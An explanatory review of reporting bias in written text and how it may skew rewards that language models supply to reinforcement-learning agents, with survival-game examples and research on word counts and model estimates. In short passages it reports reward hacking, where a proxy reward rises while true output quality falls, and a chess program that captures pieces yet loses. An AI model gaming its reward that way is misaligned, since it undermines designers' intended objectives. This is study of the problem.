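# Reporting Bias in Text and Its Effect on Language-Model Rewards for Agents

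## What does it mean to reward an agent with a language model?

Reporting bias is the gap between how often something happens or is true and how often people write about it. Newspapers cover a shipwreck at length, while a thousand uneventful crossings each get one line in a harbor ledger, so someone who knew the sea only from print would expect far too many wrecks. Language models, programs that learn to predict and produce text from very large collections of it, are in roughly the same position. In recent years, researchers have also used them to reward agents, programs that learn by trial and error. Because a language model learned from what people write, it may reward an agent for what people would write about. If it does, its rewards have a salience skew, meaning they are too large for events that readily draw notice and comment, relative to what those events contribute to the task.

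### Learning from reward in a small survival game

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and changes its behavior to collect more of them. Crafter, for example, is a common test environment for agents and a simplified, two-dimensional relative of the video game Minecraft. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced it, and later works such as *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) have used it. The player explores a map of 64 by 64 cells with forests, lakes and caves, gathers materials, makes tools and fights zombies. It must also eat, drink and sleep to survive.

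The state is everything in the world at one moment, including the parts of the map out of view. The agent receives only an observation, which is a small color image of the nearby cells with its belongings and its levels of health, food, water and rest drawn underneath. At each step it takes one of 17 actions, such as moving north or going to sleep. Its policy is the rule that turns what it observes into a probability for each action, and it learns by changing that rule.

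The reward is a single number that the agent receives at each step. An environment reward comes with the game or task. In Crafter, an episode is one life of the player, with a limit of 10,000 steps. The agent earns +1 the first time in an episode that it unlocks each of 22 achievements, such as finding water, placing a table and collecting a diamond. It also gains 0.1 for each health point it recovers and loses 0.1 for each one it loses. A second drink of water therefore earns nothing directly, but it still matters because thirst eventually drains health, and the agent can't unlock any more achievements once the player dies.

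The agent can learn this because it does not aim at the next reward. It aims at the return, the sum of the rewards still to come, and most methods discount the later ones:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after it, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks. With γ = 0.99, an achievement 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of an immediate one (0.99 to the power 99), and one 500 steps away counts for less than 0.01. Some rewards in Crafter are about that far away. For example, a sapling takes many hundreds of steps to grow into something the player can eat.

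Rewards of this kind are sparse: nearly every step gives zero reward. To collect a diamond, the player needs an iron pickaxe, which requires wood, coal, iron, a table and a furnace. The furnace requires stone, and mining stone requires a wooden pickaxe. An agent that starts out acting at random will hardly ever complete the whole sequence, and until it does, it never receives the +1 that would teach it to do so again. On Hafner's scale, which averages success over the 22 achievements and gives extra weight to the rare ones, random play scored 1.6 percent, the best learning agent of 2021 scored 10.0 percent after a million steps, and human experts scored 50.5 percent. *Select-to-Act* (2026) still names sparse and delayed rewards as an obstacle for agents that follow instructions in language.

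One of designers' two older remedies is reward shaping, which adds reward to speed up learning of the task, for instance a little for every piece of stone. Shaping is laborious and easy to get wrong. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92 percent of the researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by manual trial and error, and 89 percent said that the results were less than optimal. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the classic warning that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them and lose the game. The chapter advises designers to use the reward to express what the agent should achieve and to put knowledge of how to achieve it somewhere else.

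The other remedy is intrinsic reward, which is added to guide exploration and learning and is typically a bonus for anything new or surprising. In Hafner's test, two agents that learned from such bonuses alone scored 2.1 and 2.0 percent, barely above random play. Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) explain the problem with these bonuses in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*. The leaves of a tree keep moving in new ways, so an agent can watch them forever without learning anything useful. The agent also needs some way to tell which new things are worth seeking.

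A language-model reward is a reward signal derived from a language model's preferences, scores, similarity measures, suggested goals or code. It is attractive because language models have learned from the great deal people have written about which things are worth having. It also departs from the textbook advice by putting knowledge of how to play directly into the reward.

### Five ways a language model supplies the reward

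One method has the model choose between two captions, short texts that describe what happened or what is visible at a step. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) showed a language model pairs of on-screen messages from the dungeon game NetHack and let it pick the first, the second or neither. The model saw only the two messages, without the map, the player's health or anything that had happened before. A much smaller network, called a preference-based reward model, then learned to assign higher numbers to the preferred messages. During play, this network alone supplied the language-model part of the reward. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) applies the same method to images, using a vision-language model, one that learned from images or video paired with text, to compare scenes from a simulated robot arm's attempts at a task.

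The fitting relies on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, and that *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) applied to people's choices between short clips of an agent's behavior:

P(a over b) = exp r(a) / (exp r(a) + exp r(b))

P is the probability that the judge prefers a to b, and r is the reward that the fitted function assigns. Suppose "You found a diamond" has a reward of 2 and "You drank some water" a reward of 0.5. Then exp 2 is about 7.39, exp 0.5 is about 1.65, and P is 7.39 / 9.04, or about 0.82. In practice, the judge's choices come first, and the fitting adjusts r until the formula predicts them. The two rewards end up about 1.5 apart if the judge picks the diamond 82 times in 100, and about 4.6 apart if it picks the diamond 99 times in 100.

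So the difference in reward reflects how consistently the judge prefers one caption, which may not match how much better off the player is. Even a slight preference for the more striking caption would produce a large difference in reward if the judge showed it every time. This follows from the formula, but experiments are needed to determine whether language models have such a preference.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to both leaves P at 0.82. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore warns against reading the raw score as an absolute utility. But the zero point does matter for an agent, because it adds up its rewards over an episode. If even the dullest message gave a reward of 0.1, 100 more messages would add 10 to the total before discounting, whatever the player was doing. The choices do not determine where zero lies, so a designer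 has to set it. To reduce noise, Klissarov and colleagues set every score below a threshold to zero, so the lowest-rated messages gave no reward.

A language model can also grade a whole episode at once. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 a prompt with four parts: a description of the task, the user's objective, a text rendering of what the agent had done, and the question of whether the behavior met the objective. They converted the answer to a reward of 1 for yes or 0 for no. One of their tests was the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects. A user might want an agent that rejects any offer below 30 percent, and could convey this with a single example and a short explanation. Without the explanation, the accuracy of the model's verdicts fell by about 32 percent on average.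 Although the prompt includes both the objective and the outcome, the model can judge the episode only from the details included in the text rendering. The researchers wrote the program that produces this text by hand for each task.

Measuring similarity dispenses with questions and answers. CLIP, a vision-language model, turns a sentence and an image each into a list of numbers, a vector, and it learned from captioned pictures to make the vectors of matching pairs point in similar directions. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used this to train a simulated humanoid robot. The designer supplies a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", and the reward at each step is the cosine of the angle between the sentence's vector g and the vector s of the current image:

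reward = (g · s) / (‖g‖ ‖s‖)

The reward approaches 1 as the match gets closer. A human rater judged that the robot learned five of the eight poses tested. CLIP scores a single picture of the present moment, so the reward cannot depend on how the robot got there or on anything else the picture does not show.

The model may instead write the reward as a computer program. Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 a description of the task and the simulator's source code, and asked for a reward function in Python. For a robot hand that has to turn an object, one program combined a term for how closely the object's rotation matched the target, a term for the distance between fingertips and object, and a penalty for spinning too fast. In each of five rounds, GPT-4 wrote 16 candidates. The researchers trained an agent on each working candidate, scored the agents on the actual task, and returned the best program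 to GPT-4 with a summary of how the values of its terms had changed during training. The resulting rewards beat those of human experts on 83 percent of 29 tasks. GPT-4 saw variable names and training statistics, and never judged individual events in the agent's experience. The researchers also tested its guesses about what matters against measured results. This makes the method a case of grounding, which means tying a model's judgments to measured states and results of the environment.

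Finally, a model can propose or select the tasks. Du and colleagues tested this in a modified version of the game Crafter. At each step, a language model received a text description of the agent's surroundings and condition, along with a list of available verbs, and suggested goals. The agent earned a reward when a caption of what it had just done resembled a suggestion closely enough. It could earn a reward for each goal only once per episode. About 65 percent of the suggestions were sensible, suited to the situation and possible in the game.

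*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) took rewards from the game and used a language model only to choose what the agent would practice. It gave this "interestingness model" a description of the game, a list of tasks the agent already did well and a list of candidates, then asked which candidates were worthwhile and new enough to learn next. If the model labeled a task boring, *OMNI* multiplied that task's chance of selection by 0.001 before the final weighting. An agent can hardly learn a task that almost never comes up, so the model strongly influenced behavior without setting any reward. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) also uses a model to generate the tasks, followed by a second check on whether each one is interesting.

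Zhang and colleagues expect a language model to be a good judge of what is interesting because "humans naturally write about what they find interesting or boring". The claim is reasonable for what interests people but doubtful for what bores them, because they leave much of that out. The omission is likely to affect upkeep most, meaning the repeated routine actions that keep a good state going, such as eating, resting and repairing. An agent in a survival game cannot do without these actions.

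### Stronger agents, the same question

These experiments date mostly from 2023 and used GPT-3, Codex, Llama 2 and GPT-4. Current agents are far more capable, which changes how well they pursue a reward but does not fix a reward that favors the wrong behavior. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) explains that designers in most such training use a proxy because the true objective is hard to write down, and they count on the two rising together. But *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes training in which the proxy reward keeps climbing while the true quality of the output falls, especially when the reward model learned from few preferences.

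Some researchers now use rewards that don't depend on anyone's preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes training language models with both learned preferences and "verifiable" rewards, which come from tasks whose results can be checked. When such a check covers the whole objective, reporting bias has little opportunity to affect the reward. The risk is greater when nobody can write the check, as when judging whether a household is well kept or whether an agent has made a sensible choice about what to learn next. In these cases, designers are most tempted to ask a language model for the reward.

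A model could be excellent at recognizing events and still give too much reward for the diamond, because recognizing events correctly is a different skill from weighing them correctly. Rocamonde and colleagues found that larger versions of CLIP made better rewards, and that the humanoid learned its poses only with the largest version available. Their experiment measured whether the model could recognize a pose that the designer had already chosen. Better models may also weigh events better, but the experiment didn't test this.

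## How far does written text depart from what happens, and why?

### Counting words against the world

A language model can inherit a reporting bias only if its training text has one. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) argues that ordinary text does. At the time, most programs that gathered general knowledge from large collections of text treated repetition as evidence. One of them, Knext, extracted 327 instances of the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun and 126 of the reverse, so the count favored the correct claim. But the same reasoning fails for anything that people have little reason to mention. Cyc, a large hand-built knowledge base, once concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because the only people it contained from that period were famous.

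Gordon and Van Durme used two sets of counts. The first was Google's published frequencies of short word sequences, called n-grams, in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. The second came from Knext, a system that parses sentences and turns them into general claims such as "A person may hug a person". Knext had produced 73 million distinct claims from news, blogs, Wikipedia, old books and other collections.

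The web text contained "murdered" 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times and "hugged" 610,000 times. "Was late" outnumbered "was on time" by 15 to 1. "Won the race" appeared 66,011 times and "lost the race" 10,430 times, although most races have more losers than winners. Neutral phrases such as "entered the race" and "ran in the race" appeared only 22,512 times together, so embarrassment about losing does not explain the gap. People mentioned someone's eyes about 390 times as often as someone's spleen.

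Word counts are imprecise, since "was late" can describe the hour and a writer may prefer "took a breath" to "breathed". Knext offers a partial check because these counts include only claims about persons. It extracted the claim that a person may be late 31,168 times and the claim that a person may be on time 14 times. But it extracted claims about breathing more often than claims about murder (41,215 against 16,890), reversing the order in the word counts, partly because Knext discards claims about murder that lack a victim. The ranking of those two therefore depends on the counting method, but either count overrepresents murder relative to breathing, because a person breathes thousands of times a day and most people never murder anyone.

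These comparisons rely on common sense for the real frequencies. For crashes, however, Gordon and Van Durme compared official United States figures for 2006 with the number of times phrases such as "car crash" and "plane accident" occurred in the web text. The last column shows mentions divided by crashes.

| Vehicle | Crashes (US, 2006) | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
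| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | about 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | about 2.7 |
| Airplane | 83 | 603,933 | about 7,300 |

The crash counts behind the last column come from one country in one year, while the mentions come from pages about any country and any year, including famous disasters from decades earlier. The airplane figure therefore doesn't mean that people write about an average plane crash 7,300 times. The order of the three rows is much more reliable. For airplanes to have as low a figure as cars, the web pages would have to cover about 1.5 million plane crashes but only a single year of American car crashes.

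Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares deaths and news coverage in the United States in 2023 for 15 causes that accounted for 76 percent of all deaths. Heart disease and cancer made up 56 percent of the deaths from these causes but received 7 percent of the coverage in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the Fox News website. In the *New York Times*, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths, while heart disease caused 29 percent of the deaths and received 2.8 percent of the coverage. On average, a homicide therefore received more than 400 times as much coverage in that newspaper as a death from heart disease. Terrorism, which killed 16 people that year, had a share of the newspaper's coverage over 18,000 times its share of deaths. The three outlets made similar choices about what to cover, despite their political differences.

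News is an extreme case because editors pick stories to attract readers, but people also favor the unusual in conversation. Bergey (2023), in *Remarkable Features*, examined recordings of 64 families with young children around Chicago and a British collection of casual talk between adults. The study extracted pairs of adjectives and nouns, such as "red onion" and "wooden shoe", and asked online raters how often the thing has that feature, from 1 for never to 7 for always. Over 4,779 pairs, the estimated average was about 3.1 both for parents talking to their children and for adults talking to each other, which is close to "sometimes" and below "about half the time". For example, people say "purple carrot" but call an orange one just a carrot. Parents of the youngest children mentioned typical features a little more often, but still much less than atypical ones. *Do ever larger octopi still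 amplify reporting biases?* (2022) found the same pattern in print, where "green banana" is far more frequent than "yellow banana" in Google's collection of books.

Measurements taken from text are skewed in a similar way, but less. *How Large Are Lions?* (2019) describes a large collection of quantities extracted from web pages. The temperatures of American states came out too extreme, mostly too hot, and the weight of alfalfa came out in tons when the right unit was grams, presumably because people write about harvests and seldom about one plant. Even so, the paper judges the collection quite resistant to reporting bias, so a skewed source can still yield good estimates of some things. The paper attributes this resistance to the size of the web corpora and the collection method.

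### Why people leave out the ordinary

Gordon and Van Durme name two causes of reporting bias. One is the maxim of quantity, a rule of conversation that the philosopher Paul Grice described in 1975, under which speakers say as much as the listener needs and no more. Speakers and listeners share most of their knowledge of everyday life, so stating it usually adds nothing. The other cause is the wish to be interesting. People talk about some topics because they are drawn to them, however rare or common those topics are.

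Either cause can operate without the other. Newspapers rarely report that a particular stranger died of heart disease yesterday, although this would be informative in Grice's sense because readers can't infer it from general knowledge. Our World in Data points out that nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so the headline would be the same each morning. Readers are more likely to click on a murder, which has a name, a face and a story.

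If writers normally leave out the obvious, readers should notice when someone states it. Psychologists have tested this with short stories containing lines such as "Mary went to a restaurant. She ate there!" Liu and Demberg (2026), in *Modeling individual and item differences in atypicality inferences with ACT-R*, analyzed 1,056 responses to such stories. In half of them, readers concluded that the event was unusual for that person, for example that Mary normally only has a drink. In 43 percent, readers did not draw that conclusion, and in the rest they considered it and rejected it.

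Larger experiments by Chi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Hey, guess what*, suggest that the effect is more fragile. When a speaker mentioned a typical event without emphasis, readers more often judged it to be *more* typical for that person than readers who had not seen the mention. They consistently judged it less typical only when the speaker added emphasis, as in "And hey, guess what, she meant it!" Chi and colleagues suspect that the longer background stories in earlier experiments had suggested that conclusion to readers. These experiments test how people interpret text, while the evidence that people leave out ordinary things when they write comes from the counts.

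Gordon and Van Durme developed five hypotheses from their two causes, and illustrated them with examples but did not test them. One is that the more people expect something, the less likely they are to make it the point of a sentence. For example, people rarely mention "the man with two legs" or write "I paid for the book and then I owned it", but they do write "I crashed my car. It was totalled", because a crash might only dent the car.

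People also report what they value, even when it is unsurprising. A report on a forest fire in California will give the number of homes destroyed and people killed but not the number of chipmunks, unless they belong to a rare species. People describing someone they have met may well mention brown hair. "Brown hair" appears about 595,000 times in the web text and "red hair" about 383,000, although red hair is still greatly overrepresented for its rarity. This hypothesis matters for rewards because it means that much of what people write about is worth having, not just odd, and a model that learned from it could pick up real information about value.

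The first two hypotheses make opposite predictions about things that are both vital and expected, such as eating every day. The coverage of heart disease suggests that, at least in the news, being expected can outweigh being important.

Rarity alone does not make an event salient. A scratch on the left bicep may be less common than a pregnancy, but it rarely matters enough for anyone to report it. A program that only counted rare events would therefore be a poor model of what people write about.

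The bias also varies by genre. Sports pages report far more games than crimes, and an encyclopedia selects its events differently from a novel. *Assessing socio-economic climate impacts from text data* (2026) describes the problems this causes for researchers who use news, Wikipedia and social media to track damage from extreme weather. Droughts often receive less attention than floods and storms, and cities are often better represented than the countryside. A region can look safe in a list of disasters drawn from such text just because it has few reporters. A language model's training collection mixes many genres in proportions that its designers choose, so there is no single bias to correct.

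Some knowledge almost never appears in text. Solid objects keep their shape, nobody can grab something out of reach, and a person who walks moves their legs. People learn such things before they can speak, or along with the words, and have no reason to write them down.

### The bias as a formula

A short formula ties these observations together. Let f(e) be how often a kind of event e really happens, and r(e) the average number of times that people write about each occurrence. If nobody reports an event more than once, r(e) is simply the chance that someone reports it. The share of text about e is then

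T(e) = f(e) r(e) / Σ f(x) r(x)

where the sum runs over all kinds of event x. In words, the share of text is proportional to the real frequency times the chance of being reported. If r were the same for everything, it would cancel out and the text would match the world. For two kinds of event, a and b, the sum drops out:

T(a) / T(b) = [f(a) / f(b)] × [r(a) / r(b)]

In the crash figures, there was one plane crash for about every 52,000 car crashes, but each plane crash had about 18,000 times as many mentions as each car crash. Multiplying 1/52,000 by 18,000 gives about 0.35, the ratio of plane-crash mentions to car-crash mentions in the web text. The numbers agree because of how r is defined. Someone who counted only the mentions would find the 0.35 but couldn't separate how often crashes happen from how often people write about them. The same ratio would result if planes crashed about a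 third as often as cars and people wrote about every crash equally.

More text of the same kind does not help separate f from r, because it repeats the same product. Separating them takes either outside measurements, such as the crash statistics, or some knowledge of how people decide what to report. The second option has some promise because r is far from random. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) cites earlier research on the labels people give to images that found a pattern in the reporting bias that researchers can model.

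For some purposes, T is the right quantity. Gordon and Van Durme give the example of a program that analyzes grammar, which needs to know how often "cat" is the subject of "meow", not how often cats meow. The skew can also guide reasoning toward what matters. If we hear that John is a person, it is more useful to infer that he probably has a job than that he has skin cells.

### Routine steps in stories and instructions

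An agent's work consists largely of small routine steps, so it matters how people write about those. For *Detecting Everyday Scenarios in Narrative Texts*, Wanzare, Roth and Pinkal (2019) had annotators search 504 personal blog stories for 200 everyday activities. Eating in a restaurant took up 387 sentences in 21 stories, and going on vacation took up 325 sentences in 16. Most people surely change garbage bags more often than they go on vacation, yet replacing a garbage bag and unclogging a toilet came up in one story each, for three sentences. Changing the batteries in an alarm got two sentences.

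These numbers exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because the annotators counted only what bloggers dwelt on and ignored passing mentions, such as a customer heading into a store to pay for gas. Taking care of children is routine but still got 190 sentences, as one would expect if people write about what they value.

Even a story about an everyday activity skips most of its steps. Wanzare and colleagues quote a blogger who describes four dishes at a restaurant in Hong Kong in detail but never mentions sitting down, ordering, the waiter or the bill. The blogger does mention that another restaurant was full, which was the part of the evening that did not go as expected. Researchers who want the mundane steps have to ask for them. *Modeling Semantic Expectation* (2017) used a collection of 910 stories whose writers were told to describe an activity as if explaining it to a child. The stories included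 the routine details, which is why Wanzare and colleagues consider texts of this kind unnatural.

Instructions also leave out steps, even though their purpose is to let somebody else carry out the task. In *VirtualHome*, Puig, Ra and colleagues (2018) asked online workers to describe household activities and then to turn the descriptions into programs containing every step that a robot would need. The descriptions averaged 3.2 sentences and 21.9 words, while the programs averaged 11.6 steps. A single sentence can cover several steps, but about two words per step leaves little room to state them all. For example, "Switch on the television, and watch it from the sofa" leaves out picking up the remote control and sitting down.

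The workers still omitted steps when the instructions told them to include everything. Puig and colleagues had raters check 100 of the programs, and the raters found that 28 percent lacked minor steps and another 8 percent lacked crucial ones, such as filling a glass before drinking from it. This suggests that people leave out some routine steps unintentionally, perhaps because the steps never come to mind, rather than to spare the reader.

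Video narration has similar gaps. In the *Vid2Coach* (2025) study, specialists who teach practical skills to blind people rewrote recipes from cooking videos and had to add actions that the cooks had shown but never mentioned. *DualFact+* (2026) notes that captions for instructional videos often leave out the tool and the place, so "stir it" stands for "stir the soup in the pot with a spoon."

### Recovering what people leave unsaid

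People do reveal much of this knowledge indirectly. Gordon and Van Durme recommend looking for it in particular constructions, such as presupposition, where a speaker takes something for granted while making a different point. "Both my legs hurt" is about pain, but it shows that people normally have two legs. "I forgot the money to buy groceries" shows that people use money to buy things.

Mentions of unmet expectations are just as useful. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" makes sense only if dropped glasses often break. "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep at least once a day. Stating something explicitly can also imply that it is unusual, as when someone writes that a tree had no branches because trees usually have them. Such clues can be vague, since "a blue pencil" suggests only that pencils are not always blue.

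In 2012, Gordon and Schubert's *Using Textual Patterns to Learn Expected Event Frequencies* tried to estimate from such clues how often events happen. Their program searched news, books, blogs and Wikipedia for three types of phrase about an activity. Phrases such as "every week" state the frequency directly, although people often use them for surprising news, as in "clashes occurred almost daily". Complaints such as "Bob hasn't slept in two days" imply a minimum frequency, because people complain about a gap only when it is longer than usual. Remarks about the last or next occasion imply a maximum, since someone who showers daily would not say "I took a shower last year".

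The program counted the matches and assigned each activity to a category from hourly to yearly. When the matches suggested very different intervals, it favored the shorter one to allow for exaggeration. For example, if some people claimed not to have slept for days and others for years, it selected days.

Two judges rated 200 of the program's frequencies from 1 (agree that the claim is reasonable) to 5 (disagree). Their averages were 2.45 and 2.46, between leaning toward agreement and unsure. Labeling every activity "daily" gave worse averages of 3.06 and 3.51. The judges also thought that about 30 of 100 activities the program had classified as not regular could reasonably count as regular.

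These clues still depend on somebody having a reason to write. People may complain about a missed night's sleep, but few would note that they had not blinked for a minute. Gordon and Van Durme found a skew even in phrases that merely identify something, with people writing "plane that crashed" far more often than "plane that landed".

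## Do language models correct this skew or make it worse?

Training a language model to predict text does not directly correct the skew, because it pushes the model toward T, the share of text in the formula above, rather than f, the real frequency. A perfect predictor would mention murder as often as people write about it. But a model can also combine clues from many documents, including complaints about sleepless nights and remarks about glasses that didn't break, so it may learn a good deal that nobody states outright. Researchers have tested which tendency is stronger, and the results depend heavily on the task they gave the model.

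### The first direct test

In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) used three language models to repeat Gordon and Van Durme's comparison. They estimated how many times in a lifetime an average American does or undergoes each of 20 things. For routine actions, they multiplied a daily rate by 365 and a life expectancy of 78.54 years, so 12,000 blinks a day became 344 million in a lifetime. For events most people never experience, they used the chance of the event happening. One death in 229 is a murder, which gives about 0.004 murders per lifetime.

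BERT and RoBERTa, which fill in blanks, were given sentences such as "The person is ___" and scored the possible words. GPT-2, which continues a text, scored the next word. For each verb, the researchers kept the highest score from any sentence. They also counted how often each verb followed "person is" or "person" in Google's web n-grams, then scaled each set of numbers to add up to 1. The table shows some of the results.

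| Action or event | Times in a lifetime | Web word counts | BERT | RoBERTa | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 1.4 billion | 9.2% | 17.4% | 0.87% | 0.57% |
| Breathing | 660 million | 0.35% | 2.0% | 0.81% | 0.03% |
| Blinking | 344 million | 0.07% | 0.16% | 0 | 0 |
| Eating | 86,000 | 1.2% | 2.6% | 1.1% | 0.15% |
| Dying | 1 | 15.5% | 3.7% | 16.6% | 1.4% |
| Being murdered | 0.004 | 3.0% | 5.2% | 7.9% | 0.13% |

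Shwartz and Choi compared whole columns with reality using KL divergence, which takes the logarithm of the ratio of each action's true share to its estimated share and averages these logarithms, weighted by the true shares. A perfect match gives 0. The divergence was 2.94 for the word counts, 3.08 for RoBERTa, and 3.77 for both BERT and GPT-2. The researchers concluded that the models were further from reality than simple counting. They reported that the models estimated some frequent actions, such as blinking and eating, better than the word counts did, but estimated others, such as breathing, worse. The models also overestimated rare events such as dying even more than the word counts did.

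The individual scores are more mixed. For blinking, only BERT improved on the word counts, while RoBERTa and GPT-2 gave it a score of zero. For breathing, BERT and RoBERTa came closer to the truth than the counts did, and GPT-2 did worse. Only RoBERTa inflated dying beyond the counts. The divergence reported for BERT also looks like an error. The scores in the paper's appendix do yield about 3.1 for RoBERTa and 3.8 for GPT-2 if blinking is left out, since a score of zero would make the divergence infinite. For BERT they yield roughly 2 or less, which would put it closer to reality than the word counts.

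KL divergence is also a poor measure of how much a model exaggerates murder. Thinking, breathing and blinking carry almost 90 percent of the weight, and more than half comes from thinking alone, based on a rough figure of 50,000 thoughts a day. Comparing murder directly with breathing is simpler. The ratio of murder to breathing is 8.5 in the web counts, 9.7 in RoBERTa, 4.6 in GPT-2 and 2.5 in BERT. All four figures are somewhat too high because they include "killed" as murder. BERT and GPT-2 therefore reduced this particular skew and RoBERTa slightly increased it, but all three remained far from the actual ratio for an average person, which is about 1 murder for every 150 billion breaths.

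The test has two limitations. First, the web counts come from different text than the models learned from, so a model can exceed them without amplifying the bias of its own training data. Second, the score for a blank reflects which word is likely to come next in writing. Shwartz and Choi acknowledge that such scores are not frequencies, but tested them because people often use them as a stand-in for plausibility.

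They also had models continue descriptions of events from COPA, a set of questions about everyday causes and effects. After a man turned on a faucet, an early GPT model usually described running water. A small GPT-2 model once described a fire, and a large one described the man's blood "sprayed everywhere". A man with a parking ticket had to pay it in one continuation and was arrested in others. When the models had to choose the more plausible of two answers, the best was right 61 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for always picking the more common option.

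Shwartz and Choi then tried a remedy suggested by Gordon and Van Durme, which was to learn what normally happens from cases where people's expectations were not met. For each possible outcome, they added sentences in which it surprisingly failed to occur. If a model rated it plausible that a girl "somehow" did not lose her appetite after finding a bug in her cereal, this would count as evidence that people normally lose their appetite. Accuracy fell for four of the five models and rose by one percentage point for the other. The word "not" had little effect on the models' ratings. For example, one model rated it plausible that a cook ran out of onions and yet his eyes did not water, apparently because onions are associated with watering eyes.

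In a last experiment, they hid the color words in Wikipedia sentences and had BERT and RoBERTa predict them. The large version of BERT was right 56 percent of the time, and 70 percent after further training on more than a million such sentences. This shows that more exposure can change a model's associations, but not that the associations became truer, because the correct answer was whatever a Wikipedia author had written, even in an occasional unusual phrase like "blue cat".

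### Typical colors, where scale helped

Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) solved that problem in *The World of an Octopus* by asking online workers to rate how often each of 521 common objects comes in each of 11 colors. They then grouped the objects into those with one typical color, such as carrots, those with a few, such as apples, and those that come in any color, such as shirts. In Google's collection of books, a color word preceded about 6 percent of mentions of single-color objects and 20 percent of mentions of any-color objects, so people do seem to leave out the color when the reader can guess it.

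Small models showed the same gap. For single-color objects, picking the color that most often precedes the noun in books gave the right answer 43.9 percent of the time. RoBERTa was right 42.9 percent of the time and GPT-2 40.4 percent, even though the researchers tried several phrasings and kept the best result for each object. The models' color predictions also correlated more strongly with the text than with people's ratings.

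A year later, *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* ran the same test on much larger models. With five worked examples in the prompt, the 540-billion-parameter PaLM reached 80.8 percent on single-color objects and GPT-3 reached 82.3 percent. As the models grew, their answers increasingly agreed with people's, while their agreement with the word counts leveled off or fell. Of ten PaLM errors the researchers examined, only one was a clear mistake (red picnic baskets).

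Without the five worked examples, PaLM scored only 53 percent. Five examples can hardly teach a model the colors of almost 200 objects, so they probably made clear that the question was about the usual color and not about the next word in a typical sentence. If so, much of the bias that small or unprompted models seem to have about the world may come from how they interpret the task.

Typical color is an easy case, though. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026), a later study of vision-language models, gives two reasons. Color words are common, with "black" alone appearing in 3.2 percent of the captions in one large collection, and they combine with nouns in a regular way, so black shoes are about the same color as a black horse. By contrast, a scene "before a game" looks nothing like one "before an exam". Color is also stable. A single general statement that carrots are orange outweighs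 any number of purple carrots, and there are only 11 possible answers. The frequency of an event has no such short list, and it varies with the person, the place and the time of day.

The evidence on events is less encouraging. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) suggests that reporting bias makes it hard for a model to separate likely events from unlikely ones, because text mentions likely events too rarely and unlikely ones too often. Impossible events are easier to rule out because they hardly appear in text.

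In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) confirmed the pattern with 35 models trained only to predict text. The models compared sentences that differed in one word, such as "the cure for the disease was discovered by the doctor" and the same sentence ending in "patient", "guest", "medication" or "stamp". They were better at telling typical events from impossible ones than from unusual ones. Words related to the topic caused errors. When an impossible sentence ended in a related word ("medication") and a possible one in an unrelated word ("guest"), every model performed at or below chance, and smaller models often did better than larger ones.

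### Knowing, estimating and weighing

These experiments tend not to distinguish three abilities that matter separately for rewards. *Knowing* a mundane fact means correctly answering a question about it, such as whether people drink every day. *Estimating* means giving an event the right probability or frequency, such as how many times a day people drink. *Weighing* means giving an event its proper importance when judging something else, such as whether drinking or mining a diamond was the better choice for a Crafter player nearly dead from thirst.

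A model can accurately estimate how often people drink and still give a larger reward for a diamond than for a drink of water. Even correct frequencies could not determine the right rewards, because importance depends on the goal and the situation. Breathing is not an achievement just because people do it 23,000 times a day, and a rare diamond may well deserve a large reward. Rewarding the diamond more is wrong here because the agent is thirsty.

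The results also depend on the method of testing. The color tests mostly measure what a model knows about the world, while the sentence probabilities used in the faucet and cure experiments also reflect what it knows about how people write. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) found that models' internal representations reflect human judgments of how plausible events are, so a model may contain information that its choice of words doesn't show.

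### What newer models estimate

Newer models do much better on ordinary outcomes than GPT-2 did with the faucet. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) split 105 COPA questions into 210 pairs, such as a drought followed by crops dying, or a drought followed by contaminated water. Between 25 and 30 people rated each outcome's likelihood from 0 to 100, and eight reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated each one 30 times.

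The models' ratings largely matched people's for outcomes that were very likely or very unlikely. But the models rarely gave ratings near the middle of the scale, where people often did, and their ratings varied less than people's. More reasoning made no significant difference in a follow-up with 30 of the pairs. The models' ratings therefore seem to reflect what usually happens, but with too much confidence, which is a different error from favoring dramatic outcomes.

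Agreement with people is also an imperfect standard, because a model could match human judgments of some hazards perfectly and still be wrong about how common they are. *CogBias* (2026) summarizes decades of psychology research showing that people judge an event more frequent if examples come to mind easily, and that they overestimate the frequency of memorable hazards such as plane crashes and homicides.

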